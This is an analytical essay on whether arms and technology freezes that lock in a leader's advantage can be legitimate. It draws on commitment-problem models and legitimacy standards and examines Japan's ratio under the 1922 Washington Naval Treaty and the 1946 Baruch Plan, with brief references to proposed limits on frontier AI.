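# Whether freezes that lock in an existing technological lead can be legitimate

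## What a freeze does to a lead, and what would make it legitimate

A freeze is an agreement to stop building, testing or improving something at or near its present level. Governments have agreed on freezes for battleships and missiles, campaigners have demanded them for nuclear weapons, and in 2025 and 2026 the idea has returned for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time). Part of the appeal of a freeze is its simplicity, since the parties keep the existing balance instead of negotiating a new one.

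The main objection to a freeze is that it locks in a lead. The leading state (the one ahead in the frozen technology when the freeze begins) keeps its position, while a trailing state loses the chance to catch up. Trailing states have complained of this for a century, from Japan, which in 1922 accepted 60 per cent of the British and American allowance of battleship tonnage, to the countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty bars from having nuclear weapons. Their complaint is about legitimacy. An arrangement is legitimate if its parties have good reason to accept it, rather than just being unable to refuse it.

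Arguments about freezes often confuse whether stopping is justified with whether the shares at which the parties stop are justified. The case for stopping rests on what would happen if nobody did, such as an arms race, an accident or a war, while the case for particular shares rests on how the parties reached their present levels, what each gives up, and which other shares were available. Suppose the leading state has 100 units of some weapon and the trailing state has 60. If the danger grows with the total, a limit of 80 each is as safe as a freeze at 100 and 60, so the danger alone cannot justify the unequal limits. A trailing state that resents its share may likewise argue that the danger is exaggerated when it actually objects to the share.

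### Four designs for the same gap

Different agreements produce very different results from the same starting point of 100 to 60. In the last row of the table, the parties freeze one input to their capability but keep improving the others, so each unit of the frozen input yields twice as much as before.

| Design | Leading state | Trailing state | Gap | Trailing state as a share of the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
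| Freeze at present levels | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Both cut by half | 50 | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| Common ceiling at 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 100% |
| One input frozen, the rest doubling in yield | 200 | 120 | 80 | 60% |

Cutting both sides by half narrows the gap but doesn't change the ratio. Whether that helps the trailing state depends on the technology. If fleets would fight each other, 30 against 50 may be no better than 60 against 100. If a small number of weapons is enough to deter an attack, the ratio matters less than whether 30 is above that number. The common ceiling removes the inequality, but only the leader has to cut, so it has a reason to refuse.

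The freeze on one input has the least predictable effect, because the same agreement can widen the lead or erase it, depending on how fast each state improves its yield. The doubling in the table assumes that both improve equally fast. If the leader raises its yield by half and the trailing state by only a fifth, the result is 150 to 72, and the trailing state falls from 60 to 48 per cent of the leader's level. If the trailing state instead doubles its yield by copying existing methods while the leader gains a fifth, both reach 120.

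The effect on a lead therefore depends largely on what the parties freeze. A freeze on stocks, such as ships or warheads, limits numbers but not quality, so it favours whichever side improves faster. Stocks also age, so the rules on replacement can matter as much as the totals. A freeze on activities, such as testing or production, tends to favour the side that has already done more of them. A state that has run hundreds of tests, for example, keeps data that a state about to start testing can no longer collect. Knowledge is harder to freeze. If the leader stops doing new research while existing results continue to spread, the lead erodes, but it may last much longer if the agreement also restricts publication and the movement of specialists.

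Saying that a freeze locks in a lead is also a claim about what would have happened without it. If the leader starts with 100 units and adds 5 a year, while the trailing state starts with 60 and adds 10, the trailing state would draw level in eight years, and a freeze would prevent that. If the growth rates were swapped, the gap would grow from 40 to 80 over the same eight years, and a freeze would protect the trailing state from falling further behind. Since neither side can observe the future that the freeze prevents, they can disagree in good faith about whom it favours.

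### The commitment problem from both sides

Even a freeze that both sides want may fail because one of them cannot credibly promise to keep its part later. This is a commitment problem. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), used it to explain preventive war. In his model two states divide something of value again and again. One is rising: its chance of winning a war is p₁ now and a higher p₂ from the next period onwards. War is costly, so the rising state would like to promise moderation. Once it is stronger, however, it will demand everything that its rival would rather concede than fight over, and both of them know this today. The most it can offer in the meantime is the whole of what is at stake in the first period, and that may be too little. The declining state attacks at once if

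δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where c is its cost of war and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight that the states give to the next period relative to the present one. Roughly, war comes when the expected decline is too large for the cost of fighting to outweigh. Two features of the result matter for freezes. The declining state does not fear an attack; it fears the peace terms that it will have to accept later. And each state in the model understands the other's aims perfectly, so better assurances of good intentions would not help.

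Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gave the mechanism a general form that covers coups and civil wars as well. Let M₁ and M₂ be what the rising and the declining side can each secure by using its power, and V the total value to divide. Bargaining breaks down when

δM₁(next) − M₁(now) > V − [M₁(now) + M₂(now)]

The left side is the shift in power, and the right side is the surplus that the parties save by not fighting. If the total is 100, and by force the declining side could secure 60 today and the rising side 20, a fight would waste 20. If the rising side expects to be able to secure 45 in the next period, the shift is 25, and for patient states (δ close to 1) no credible promise is large enough. If it expects 35, the shift is 15 and a bargain remains possible. Less wasteful ways of using power therefore make a bargain harder to reach. Sabotage, or a sprint to build as much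 as possible before the deadline, may waste less than a war, so a smaller shift could rule out a bargain.

A freeze appeals to a leading state that expects to lose its lead because the state does not have to believe its rival's promises about the future if the shift in power that would make them worthless never happens. Fearon's example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced such a promise. Fearon argues that this probably made German leaders more willing to risk war, though he does not claim that it caused the war by itself. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies the argument to the period before one state develops superintelligent AI and concludes that commitment problems significantly increase the risk of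 a pre-emptive war.

The trailing state faces the same difficulty. Before the freeze, it can offer to give up its future growth, and in exchange it may receive technology, money, security guarantees, or a promise that the leader will cut later. Once it has stopped, let its specialists go and closed its plants, it has less to bargain with, and the leader has less reason to compensate it. Fearon describes a close parallel in the Winter War of 1939. Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad, in large part because the Finns did not trust him to refrain from using the islands to press for more. The concession would have weakened Finland in the next negotiation, and stopping a weapons or research programme can weaken a trailing state in the same way.

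The models also suggest that the problem is easier to manage when power shifts gradually. In a later model of Fearon's that Powell examines, states bargain over territory that is itself a source of power, and they never fight so long as small concessions produce only small changes in the balance of power. Powell calculates that if war destroys a fraction d of what is at stake, a sudden jump of at least d/(1 − d) in the chance of winning is needed to guarantee a war, or 25 percentage points if war destroys a fifth. By extension, a freeze in stages, with compensation at each stage, should be easier to sustain than a complete halt now in exchange for payment in ten years. Fearon adds that states can sometimes transfer the sources of power themselves. In the European balance-of-power system, a state that gained territory would sometimes allow its rivals matching gains, which reduced their reason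 to attack. Compensation of this kind does not depend on a promise of later payment, but it is the kind a leader will be slowest to grant, because it narrows the lead.

### Standards of legitimacy

None of this settles whether the trailing state ought to accept the freeze, which may be stable only because that state cannot escape it. Four standards help to judge whether it should accept: consent without coercion, a fair procedure, benefit to every party compared with no deal, and a justification for the inequality itself.

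International law enforces only a narrow version of the standard of consent. Older doctrine accepted treaties that a victor had imposed by force. That began to change in 1928, when states renounced war as an instrument of policy in the Kellogg-Briand Pact, and changed more clearly with the United Nations Charter. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969, in force since 1980) codified the newer rule. Article 52, as reproduced by the Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization (AALCO), makes a treaty void if its conclusion "has been procured by the threat or use of force" in violation of the Charter's principles. The article does not mention economic pressure. A trailing state therefore has a legal argument under Article 52 if it signs because its rival has threatened to bomb its laboratories, but would find that argument much harder to make if the threat was to cut off its trade.

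A moral standard of consent has to be stricter. Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, argue that the consent of states does not suffice to make an international institution legitimate. Weak states join bodies such as the World Trade Organization because staying out would harm them badly, and consent under such conditions is barely voluntary. Many governments also violate their own citizens' rights and have no legitimacy to pass on. Buchanan and Keohane don't require every state's consent either, since this would give tyrannies a veto. They propose a strong presumption that an institution needs the ongoing consent of democratic states that respect rights, and mention periodic reaffirmation of its founding treaty as one way to obtain that consent. Their proposal fits a trade body better than a freeze, because a freeze that leaves out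 an undemocratic state with a large programme may fail, whatever its moral standing. The negotiators will therefore need that state's agreement anyway.

The essay treats legitimacy as a lower standard than justice. An institution can be worth supporting even if it is not fully fair, because people disagree about what fairness requires and because progress towards it needs working institutions. Buchanan and Keohane require that an institution does not persist in serious injustice, that it provides benefits its members could not otherwise get, and that its conduct matches its professed goals and procedures. They treat these requirements as matters of degree, not absolute conditions. Under the third, a leader that promised to cut later and then does not try damages the standing of the whole agreement. Buchanan and Keohane also hold that an institution's legitimacy comes into question if a feasible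 alternative would bring significantly greater benefits without excessive transition costs. A plain freeze is therefore open to challenge wherever the parties could have had an equally safe agreement with a catch-up allowance, which is a right of the trailing parties to grow up to a stated level while the leaders hold still or cut.

There is good reason to require that a freeze leave each party better off than it would be with no deal, because a trailing state is giving up a means of defence or growth that it may be unable to recover. This is stricter than Buchanan and Keohane's standard, which does not require every rule to serve every member's interest. The no-deal baseline should exclude the leader's threats. Suppose the trailing state can expect 50 without an agreement, and the leader's threats would reduce this to 30. An offer worth 35 is a gain of 5 compared with the position under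 threat, but a loss of 15 compared with the position without the threats.

Fair procedure concerns who drafts the terms, who may amend them, and what information the parties have when they decide. Buchanan and Keohane put great weight on outsiders, arguing that an institution should give public reasons for its controversial decisions, release enough information for independent critics to check them, and leave its own goals open to revision. Trailing states have grounds to doubt that arms control negotiations meet these standards. *New research on interstate rivalry and state support for arms control* (Peace Research Center Prague, 2025) describes Tobias Risse's argument that major powers shape the negotiations to escape limits on their own weapons and place heavier ones on their rivals. He argues that this is why weaker states with a major power as a rival support arms control less.

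Most freezes are weakest on the remaining standard. Buchanan and Keohane concede that a ban on violating basic human rights does not answer the complaint that rich countries dominate institutions and take an unjustifiable share of the benefits. They expect continued disagreement about how much unfairness an institution can contain before it loses legitimacy. A defender of a 100-to-60 freeze needs to justify both those shares and how long they will last. The leader's refusal to accept anything else explains the shares but does not justify them. Grandfathering, which sets each party's allowance by what it already has, is practical because everyone can find the starting figures, but it rewards whoever built most before the talks began.

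Inequality can outlast the clause that created it, so this standard is hard to apply to a treaty's text alone. In *Unequal power and the institutional design of global governance*, Fehl (2013) studied arms control institutions since 1945. She found that new forms of inequality repeatedly replaced or supplemented old ones as states adapted to changes in power and moral expectations, but she found no recent trend towards deeper inequality. One form is hierarchy, by which she means any recognised difference in members' rights. Others are exclusivity, as in the clubs of supplier states that control exports of sensitive technology, and informality, where states work through looser arrangements instead of binding treaties. Fehl notes that an exclusive club needs more enforcement power than a hierarchy does, for instance control over the technology itself. A trailing state could thus win equal limits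 in a treaty and still fall further behind because a suppliers' club that excludes it decides what it may buy.

### Where the standards conflict

A fair procedure and a fair outcome do not always go together. Fehl gives the example of the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel landmines, which some observers celebrated as a defeat for the great powers because other states concluded it over American objections. Those states succeeded by keeping potential spoilers out of the process, which made the negotiations less egalitarian than those on an earlier weapons convention. Buchanan and Keohane note a drawback of openness, citing work by David Stasavage showing that negotiators who bargain in public have an incentive to posture, which raises the risk that talks collapse.

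Consent conflicts most directly with commitment. If consent has to be ongoing, the parties need some way out, such as a sunset clause that ends the restrictions on a fixed date unless they renew them, or a withdrawal clause that lets one party leave after giving notice. These exits make the trailing state's acceptance more genuine and give it some leverage over a leader that has not delivered the promised compensation. But they also revive the leader's original fear that the trailing state will take the compensation, wait, and then start catching up again. A freeze without exits addresses that fear but requires the trailing state to trust the leader indefinitely.

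The alternative to an unequal freeze may be a catastrophe. Buchanan and Keohane allow that an institution can fail one or two of their tests and still be legitimate, but only if no better arrangement is feasible, the situation without the institution is sufficiently grim, and there is reason to believe that the institution has both the resources and the political will to correct its defects. A leader that invokes the danger of catastrophe has addressed only the second condition. It must also show that a more equal agreement was not feasible and that the inequality in this one will be corrected.

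## Japan's 60 per cent in the Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan began competing to build ever larger battleships. On 12 November 1921 the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that all three stop, scrap ships that he named, and keep their fleets in the ratio 10:10:6. Japan's navy wanted 7, but Japan's chief delegate signed for 6 on 6 February 1922, and the country remained in the treaty until it expired at the end of 1936.

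### What the treaty froze

The treaty set totals for aircraft carriers and for capital ships, meaning battleships and battle cruisers. The text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), contains these allowances:

| Power | Capital-ship ceiling (tons) | Capital ships kept | Carrier ceiling (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 18 | 135,000 |
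| British Empire | 525,000 | 20 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 10 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 10 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 10 | 60,000 |

The British figure counts the ships left after two new ones had replaced four old ones. The ceilings governed replacements, and since no new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons, they eventually left room for 15 American, 15 British and 9 Japanese ships. Under a building holiday, no party could start a new capital ship for ten years from 12 November 1921, except for the two British ships and some French and Italian replacements from 1927.

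The parties also froze much of the quality of their fleets. They could add protection against aircraft and submarines to the ships they kept, but with a few exceptions they could not fit heavier guns or thicker side armour. Japan therefore could not make up for a smaller battle fleet by building better battleships. However, the treaty set no overall limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines. It only limited individual ships to 10,000 tons, and new ones to 8-inch guns. The political scientist Hedley Bull later argued that the limits on big-gun ships had stimulated work on carriers and submarines, as Ernest May recalls in his foreword to Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994).

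Secretary of State Hughes defended the ratio as a record of existing naval strength. In a State Department telegram, *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, he described the alternatives as competition or "stopping where we are". He wrote that the United States had taken the navies as they stood, with credit for work already done on unfinished ships, rather than selecting a ratio for Japan. By that measure the ratio was closer to 10 to 5, so he considered 10 to 6 generous.

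The ratio grandfathered existing naval strength, and the result depended on what the Americans chose to count. The United States had seven battleships and six battle cruisers under construction, so counting only finished ships would have left out much American tonnage. The negotiators also did not base every country's limit on its existing strength. France kept ships totalling 221,170 metric tons, but its ceiling was 177,800, so its fleet would have to shrink as old ships wore out.

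### Why Japan asked for 70 per cent

Sadao Asada, a historian who worked from the Japanese navy's records for his chapter in Goldstein and Maurer, traces Japan's demand for 70 per cent to the navy's doctrines of 1907. Its planners held that a fleet crossing the Pacific would need to be at least 50 per cent larger than the fleet defending against it. At a ratio of 10 to 7, the American fleet would be 1.43 times the size of Japan's, just short of that margin, while at 10 to 6 it would be 1.67 times the size. The threshold fell at 66.7 per cent of American strength, which is why officers treated the difference between 60 and 70 per cent as the difference between defeat and victory.

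The difference looks even larger under the square law, a simple model of combat from the same period by the British engineer Frederick Lanchester. If every ship can fire at any enemy ship and sinks enemies at a constant rate, a larger fleet fires more shots and spreads the enemy's shots over more targets, so its fighting strength grows with the square of its numbers. The last column below gives the number of American ships left after a battle to the finish.

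| Japanese ships per 10 American | American advantage in numbers | Japanese strength by the square law | American ships left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.67 | 0.36 | 8.0 |
| 6.5 | 1.54 | 0.42 | 7.6 |
| 7 | 1.43 | 0.49 | 7.1 |

Cutting Japan's ratio from 70 to 60 per cent removes a seventh of its ships but about a quarter of its strength. The model assumes that the ships are equally good, that all of them are in range at once, and that neither side retreats or receives reinforcements. Under those assumptions, Japan also loses at 70 per cent. The planners' rule makes sense only if the attacker arrives weakened. A fleet that sets out with 1.5 times the defender's numbers and loses a third of them on the way arrives with no advantage.

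American planners used nearly the same margin. According to Asada, the Japanese naval staff obtained a confidential American war plan in October 1920 and concluded from such reports that the US Navy thought it needed a superiority of at least three to two to advance into the western Pacific. Vice-Admiral Kato Kanji, the chief naval expert in Japan's delegation, said this was why the United States insisted on 60 per cent and Japan on 70. No ratio could satisfy both navies, because any Japanese fleet large enough to stop an American advance would be too large for the Americans to be confident of advancing.

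Kato Kanji's second argument was that the United States needed fewer ships in peacetime because it could turn its factories over to shipbuilding once a war began. Japan had no such reserve and would have to fight with the ships it had. He concluded that Japan, as a sovereign state, was entitled to parity and that 70 per cent was already its greatest concession. The argument has some force, since a limit on finished weapons does not limit the capacity to make more. But the same industrial gap would have left Japan in a much worse position without a treaty.

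### What Japan received

Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister and head of the Japanese delegation, drew the opposite conclusion from America's industrial strength. He had planned the fleet of eight battleships and eight battle cruisers with which Japan was trying to keep up. But in February 1919 he told a budget subcommittee of the Diet, the Japanese parliament, that if Japan tried to compete with the United States, "it is a foregone conclusion that we are simply not up to it". In July 1921 a naval committee told him that Japan absolutely required 70 per cent. He ignored this advice, and when Hughes made his proposal, he decided almost at once that Japan had to accept.

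Relief from the naval race therefore benefited Japan. An American critic of the treaties, in Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties* (1922), wrote that less naval competition might save Japan from ruin. The size of the benefit depends on what the United States would have done without the treaty. If Congress had refused to fund the rest of the American programme, which is quite possible, Japan might have passed 60 per cent anyway.

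Kato Tomosaburo asked for a freeze on bases in return for accepting the lower ratio. In Article XIX, the three Pacific powers agreed not to build new fortifications or naval bases in specified territories, or to expand existing repair facilities and coastal defences there. For the United States, this covered the Philippines, Guam and the Aleutians, but not Hawaii. For Britain, it covered Hong Kong and island possessions east of 110 degrees longitude, which excluded Singapore. Japan accepted the same restriction in the Kuriles, the Bonins, the Ryukyus, Formosa and some smaller groups, but not in its home islands.

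Bases mattered because a fleet far from home needs docks, fuel and repairs. The United States made its numerical advantage harder to use near Japan by leaving the Philippines and Guam as they were. Asada judges that the treaty made an offensive across the Pacific strategically infeasible for either navy. Kato Tomosaburo thought the bases more important than haggling over ratios. Some American officers agreed and were alarmed. The critic of 1922 called the argument over a ratio of 6 or 7 "a cloud of dust" that hid Japan's real objective.

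The fortification ban was well suited to overcoming the commitment problem that makes trailing states doubt a leader's promises. The United States and Britain accepted the ban at the same time as Japan accepted the 60 per cent ratio, and both terms lasted equally long, so Japan did not have to disarm first and trust them to make their concession later.

Japan also kept the *Mutsu*, a newly launched battleship that was then the largest in the world. In exchange, according to Naval Gazing (2018), the Americans completed the *Colorado* and the *West Virginia*, the British won the right to build two new battleships, and more old ships were scrapped. The *Mutsu* had great symbolic value, but the exchange did not change the ratio Hughes had set.

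### The telegrams that the Americans read

Hughes negotiated with secret access to Japan's instructions. A small codebreaking bureau under Herbert Yardley, funded jointly by the State and War Departments, was reading the telegrams between Tokyo and its delegation. On 28 November 1921 Tokyo instructed the delegates to fall back to 10 to 6.5 if they had to, and as a last resort to accept 10 to 6 in exchange for a standstill on Pacific fortifications. From then on Hughes had little reason to offer more than 6. Yardley revealed this in his 1931 memoir, *The American Black Chamber*.

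Whether this invalidates Japan's consent depends on what consent requires. Nobody threatened Japan with force, and the race that Hughes named as the alternative was already under way when he made his offer. Kato Tomosaburo had also decided to accept the American proposal before that telegram went out, and he told Tokyo that "Anglo-American coercion" was a fantasy. The interception probably affected the terms of the agreement but not whether Japan agreed. At most it lowered Japan's share from 6.5 to 6 against the American 10. Even at 6.5, the Americans would have had an advantage of 1.54 to 1, still above the margin that Japanese planners feared.

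The procedure was still unfair. The United States knew the lowest ratio Japan would accept, and Japan did not know this, so the division of the gains reflected that knowledge as well as the merits of each side's case. Japan had spied too, but the American war plan it obtained did not show what Hughes would settle for. The disclosure came in 1931, a year after a bitter quarrel within Japan over the ratio, when it could only help the officers who had always said the Americans had cheated Japan.

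### From battleships to cruisers

Kato Kanji never accepted the ratio. On the day Japan agreed to it, a witness saw him in tears, shouting, "As far as I am concerned, war with America starts now." In May 1922 he became vice-chief of the Naval General Staff, the body that drew up war plans. Its revised defence policy, which took effect in February 1923, named the United States as the chief enemy of both services and treated a clash as inevitable. Kato Tomosaburo, by then prime minister and seriously ill, reluctantly consented and died that August. The cuts also hit the navy's personnel hard. The class that entered the Naval Academy in 1922 was less than a fifth the size of the one before.

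The Japanese navy tried to make up for its lower ratio with training and new weapons. It built large submarines to wear down an American fleet as it crossed the Pacific, and it drilled so relentlessly at night that a collision of cruisers in August 1927 caused 120 casualties. Japan and the United States also turned to ship classes the treaty had not capped. A conference at Geneva in 1927 tried to limit these auxiliary vessels, and the United States wanted to apply the 10:10:6 ratio to them as well.

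At Geneva, the parties reversed their positions on the principle of existing strength. The Japanese delegates proposed basing the limits on the ships each side had or had authorised, which would have given Japan slightly more than 70 per cent of the American total. Before the conference opened, the American naval adviser, Rear-Admiral Hilary Jones, had told the Japanese informally that the United States would obtain a 10:10:6 ratio in auxiliary vessels through a naval race if the powers did not agree to it. A compromise between the Japanese and British delegates at 65 per cent in cruisers and destroyers, or 68.7 per cent with submarines included, met opposition in both Tokyo and the American delegation. The conference then collapsed because the British and Americans could not agree on cruisers.

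Existing strength supported Japan's case even more clearly before the London conference of 1930. Kato Kanji, now chief of the Naval General Staff, pointed out that Japan had 74 per cent of American auxiliary strength and over 80 per cent in heavy cruisers. The British and Americans replied that if 60 per cent had been acceptable at Washington, it should be acceptable at London. Hughes had presented existing strength as a neutral standard in 1921, but now that it supported Japan, the leading powers relied on precedent instead. This change weakens the case that the ratio was fair more than anything in the original bargain does.

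Tokyo went to London with three demands: 70 per cent in total auxiliary tonnage, 70 per cent in heavy cruisers, and 78,000 tons of submarines. On 13 March 1930 the American senator David Reed and the Japanese ambassador Matsudaira Tsuneo reached a compromise:

- Japan would have 69.75 per cent of the American total in auxiliary ships.
- In heavy cruisers it would have 60 per cent on paper. The United States would hold back three of its cruisers until after 1936, so that Japan's actual share stayed slightly above 70 per cent during the treaty.
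- In submarines the two would be equal, at 52,700 tons each.

The delayed cruisers gave Japan roughly the strength it wanted for six years, while the Americans secured the principle without yet enforcing it. But this only postponed the inequality until the treaty came up for renewal, so every Japanese officer could see that his country's position would worsen if it stayed in the treaty. Equality in submarines did not help much either, because Japan intended to use them against battleships, not other submarines, and 52,700 tons was a third less than its planners thought they needed. Article 1 of the London treaty, in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, also extended the battleship holiday by barring the parties from starting replacement capital ships from 1931 to 1936, again with an exception for France and Italy.

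### The revolt in Japan

Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi accepted the compromise against the open opposition of the Naval General Staff, after the emperor urged him to conclude a treaty in the interest of world peace. Japan signed the London treaty on 22 April 1930. In July the Supreme Military Council told the emperor that the navy opposed continuing the treaty beyond 1936. The quarrel over whether a government could overrule the staff on the size of the fleet became a national crisis, and in November an assassin attacked Hamaguchi, who died of his wounds.

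Historians call the two camps the treaty faction and the fleet faction. The treaty faction held important posts in the Navy Ministry and had good arguments. In 1928 a committee under Vice-Admiral Nomura Kichisaburo had found the Washington treaty on the whole advantageous to Japan, because it set fixed limits on the navies of two much stronger industrial powers. But the committee insisted on 70 per cent for auxiliary ships. It reasoned that Japan had accepted 60 per cent in battleships only in return for the standstill on bases, and had never given up 70 per cent as a general standard.

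The fleet faction prevailed within the navy. Osumi Mineo, who as vice-minister had rejected the compromise at Geneva, was navy minister from 1933 to 1936 and forced the leading supporters of limitation into retirement. *Return to great power competition*, a study of Japan's rejection of the naval treaties, finds that the navy lost control of the public debate after the London conference and the Japanese army's seizure of Manchuria in 1931, and from mid-1933 tried to regain it with a stream of booklets and pamphlets.

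By 1934 Japan wanted to abolish the ratios rather than improve its own. In a Philadelphia speech that November, summarised in a newspaper report in Papers Past's *No Ratios*, Ambassador Saito Hiroshi called for parity through a common upper limit for all navies. The following month he said that Japan would discard half of its navy if the three powers agreed on such a limit, according to Papers Past's *Naval Treaty Denounced*. A common limit at half of Japan's battleship allowance would have required the United States to cut its own allowance by 70 per cent, compared with Japan's 50. It would also have given Japan, whose fleet faced one ocean, the same limit as a country with coasts on two.

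Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934 that it would terminate the treaty. Ambassador Saito explained in the accompanying note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, that his government wanted to end the ratio system and abolish or strictly limit "aggressive war vessels". Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but none had agreed.

Article XXIII of the Washington treaty explains the timing. The treaty would stay in force until at least 31 December 1936, and ending it required two years' notice, so a party that wanted it to end on that date had to give notice by the end of 1934. No party could leave earlier, though it could suspend most obligations during a war. Notice from one party ended the treaty for all five. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, regards the treaty as a relative success and cites it as a reason to leave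 a withdrawal clause out of an AI agreement if no outsider could catch up. The fixed term kept Japan in the treaty while the fleet faction gained influence, but it also gave that faction a date to work towards.

American officials did not dispute Japan's right to leave the naval treaty. A telegram from the end of 1934 in the State Department's files distinguished Japan's legal right to end that treaty from its illegal breach of the Nine-Power Treaty, also signed in 1922, which bound its signatories to respect China's independence. Japan withdrew from a second London conference in 1936, and the naval limits lapsed at the end of that year.

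### Whether any ratio would have held

Cordell Hull, the American Secretary of State, answered the charge of unfairness on the day the notice arrived. In *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull* (1934), he rejected equality of armament and defended equality of security, arguing that nations have different defensive needs. Admiral William Pratt, who had advised the American delegation in London, wrote that year that Japan could not justify a higher ratio on security grounds and that "technical men know it", as Papers Past's *Not Justified* reported.

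Hull's principle is sound, but it does not by itself justify 60 per cent. Both navies more or less believed that an attacker needed 1.5 times the defender's strength. If so, Japan would be safe with at least 67 per cent of American strength, and the United States would be safe until Japan had 150 per cent. A security argument for 60 per cent must also rely on the American need to keep ships in the Atlantic and the Caribbean, or on the ban on Pacific bases, which made the American margin hard to use. The ban made the bargain of 1922 defensible. The same ratio for cruisers in 1930 was harder to justify, because the leading powers offered no new concession on bases in exchange.

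Japan may also have been secure enough under the treaty and objected to the humiliation. Kato Kanji wrote to a colleague in February 1930 that the real issue was no longer naval power but "our national prestige and credibility". The demand for a common limit fits this reading, since a government that cared only about its margin would have asked for 70 per cent again. But prestige and strategy are hard to separate, because parity would have helped Japan greatly in a war in the western Pacific. By the late 1920s, Kato had concluded that even 70 per cent was too little.

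That last fact favours a third explanation, that no ratio the Americans could have accepted would have lasted, because Japan's aims were incompatible with the settlement. After 1931 Japan was pursuing an expansion in China that the United States opposed, and its navy, which was preparing for war with America, did not want limits. *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System* (Fatton 2017) asks why the government adopted the navy's strategic requirements despite the risk. Thomas Buckley, writing in Goldstein and Maurer, puts more of the blame on the United States, which he argues pursued technical ratios and neglected the political settlement that was supposed to support them.

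Changed aims are probably the best explanation for Japan's exit, but the ratio still mattered. The officers who wanted to leave had wanted to since 1921, well before Manchuria, but they only later came to control the navy. Prime Minister Saito Makoto, himself an admiral, said in 1933 that the turmoil had its roots in Kato Kanji's hostility to the policy of Kato Tomosaburo. The unequal share gave Kato Kanji a simple grievance that other officers could rally around. A ratio of 70 per cent would have weakened that grievance, though it would not have reconciled him to the treaty.

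The treaty also gave moderates no lawful way to improve Japan's share without the other parties' agreement. Article XXI provided only for a conference after eight years to consider technical developments, and for talks if a party's security needs changed. The treaty included no catch-up allowance and stated no condition under which Japan's 6 would become 7. A Japanese government that wanted a different share could either persuade the two powers that benefited from the existing one or end the limits for everyone.

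## The Baruch Plan and the question of who gives up the lead first

In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that no country have any. This offered every other country an equal share, whereas the leading powers had offered Japan a smaller one in 1922. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about the order. The American government wanted international control to be working before it gave up its bombs, and the Soviet government wanted it to destroy them first.

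The UN General Assembly authorised an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946 to work out how to confine atomic energy to peaceful uses. The American stockpile was tiny, at around seven bombs according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of what these negotiations can teach about later technologies such as AI, though one American war plan from that month assumed 196. But the United States had the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, the laboratory at Los Alamos, a supply of uranium, and the only large group of people who had ever made a bomb.

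Officials disagreed about how long this lead would last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, estimated in September 1944 that it would last no more than three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, usually said twenty. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. These estimates affected what each man would trade the monopoly for, because a four-year lead was worth giving up for a world without bombs, while a twenty-year lead looked worth keeping.

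### An authority that would own the dangerous plants

The first detailed American plan was *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). A board of consultants to the State Department wrote it, with J. Robert Oppenheimer as the leading physicist. Historians call it the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, who led the committee that oversaw the board, and David Lilienthal, the board's chairman.

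The consultants thought that inspectors could not reliably police national programmes, so they proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own the world's uranium and thorium and run every activity with a military use. Countries could still operate power stations and research reactors under licence. Any government that ran its own bomb-fuel plant would be openly breaking the rules, so inspectors would not have to judge the plant's purpose. The Authority would also do its own research on explosives, and recent proposals for a jointly run AI project include a similar idea.

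The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among several countries so that if the system collapsed and governments seized the plants on their territory, no country would be far ahead. The consultants also hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in another isotope that would make it useless for bombs, but critics, including Groves, soon pointed out that this was impractical.

In the section reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the consultants accepted that the American monopoly could not last and that any system of control would probably end it sooner. They insisted on only one early step, bringing raw materials under control. They wrote that the timing of the handover of American bombs and plants was a matter for negotiation. It might decide whether other countries accepted the plan, but it would not affect whether the plan worked. By their account,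 effective control did not require the United States to disarm last.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report nevertheless assured American readers that large plants would stay in the United States throughout the transition, and that if the plan broke down, the country would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". It also proposed sharing American knowledge in stages. The commission would receive some theoretical facts at once, the Authority would receive more when it began work, and the details of weapons could wait until the Authority took up research on explosives.

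### What Baruch changed

President Truman gave the task of presenting a plan to Bernard Baruch, a financier with good standing in Congress. Baruch did so on 14 June 1946, in the speech printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He kept the Authority but left more of the mining and refining to private industry. He also left the exact stages to a future charter, though his speech implies roughly this order:

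1. Governments agree on the Authority's powers and the penalties for violations, and the United States discloses enough for them to understand its proposals.
2. The Authority surveys the world's uranium and thorium and brings them under its control.
3. It takes over the plants that can produce dangerous quantities of bomb material, and licenses and inspects other atomic work.
4. Once this system is operating effectively, the United States stops making bombs, disposes of those it has, and gives the Authority full information on production.

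Baruch gave no date for the last stage, whereas Japan had known in 1922 when its treaty could end. That stage depended on a judgement that control was adequate, and Baruch did not say who would make that judgement. He also made the American contribution subject to the country's "constitutional processes", so Congress could have held it up.

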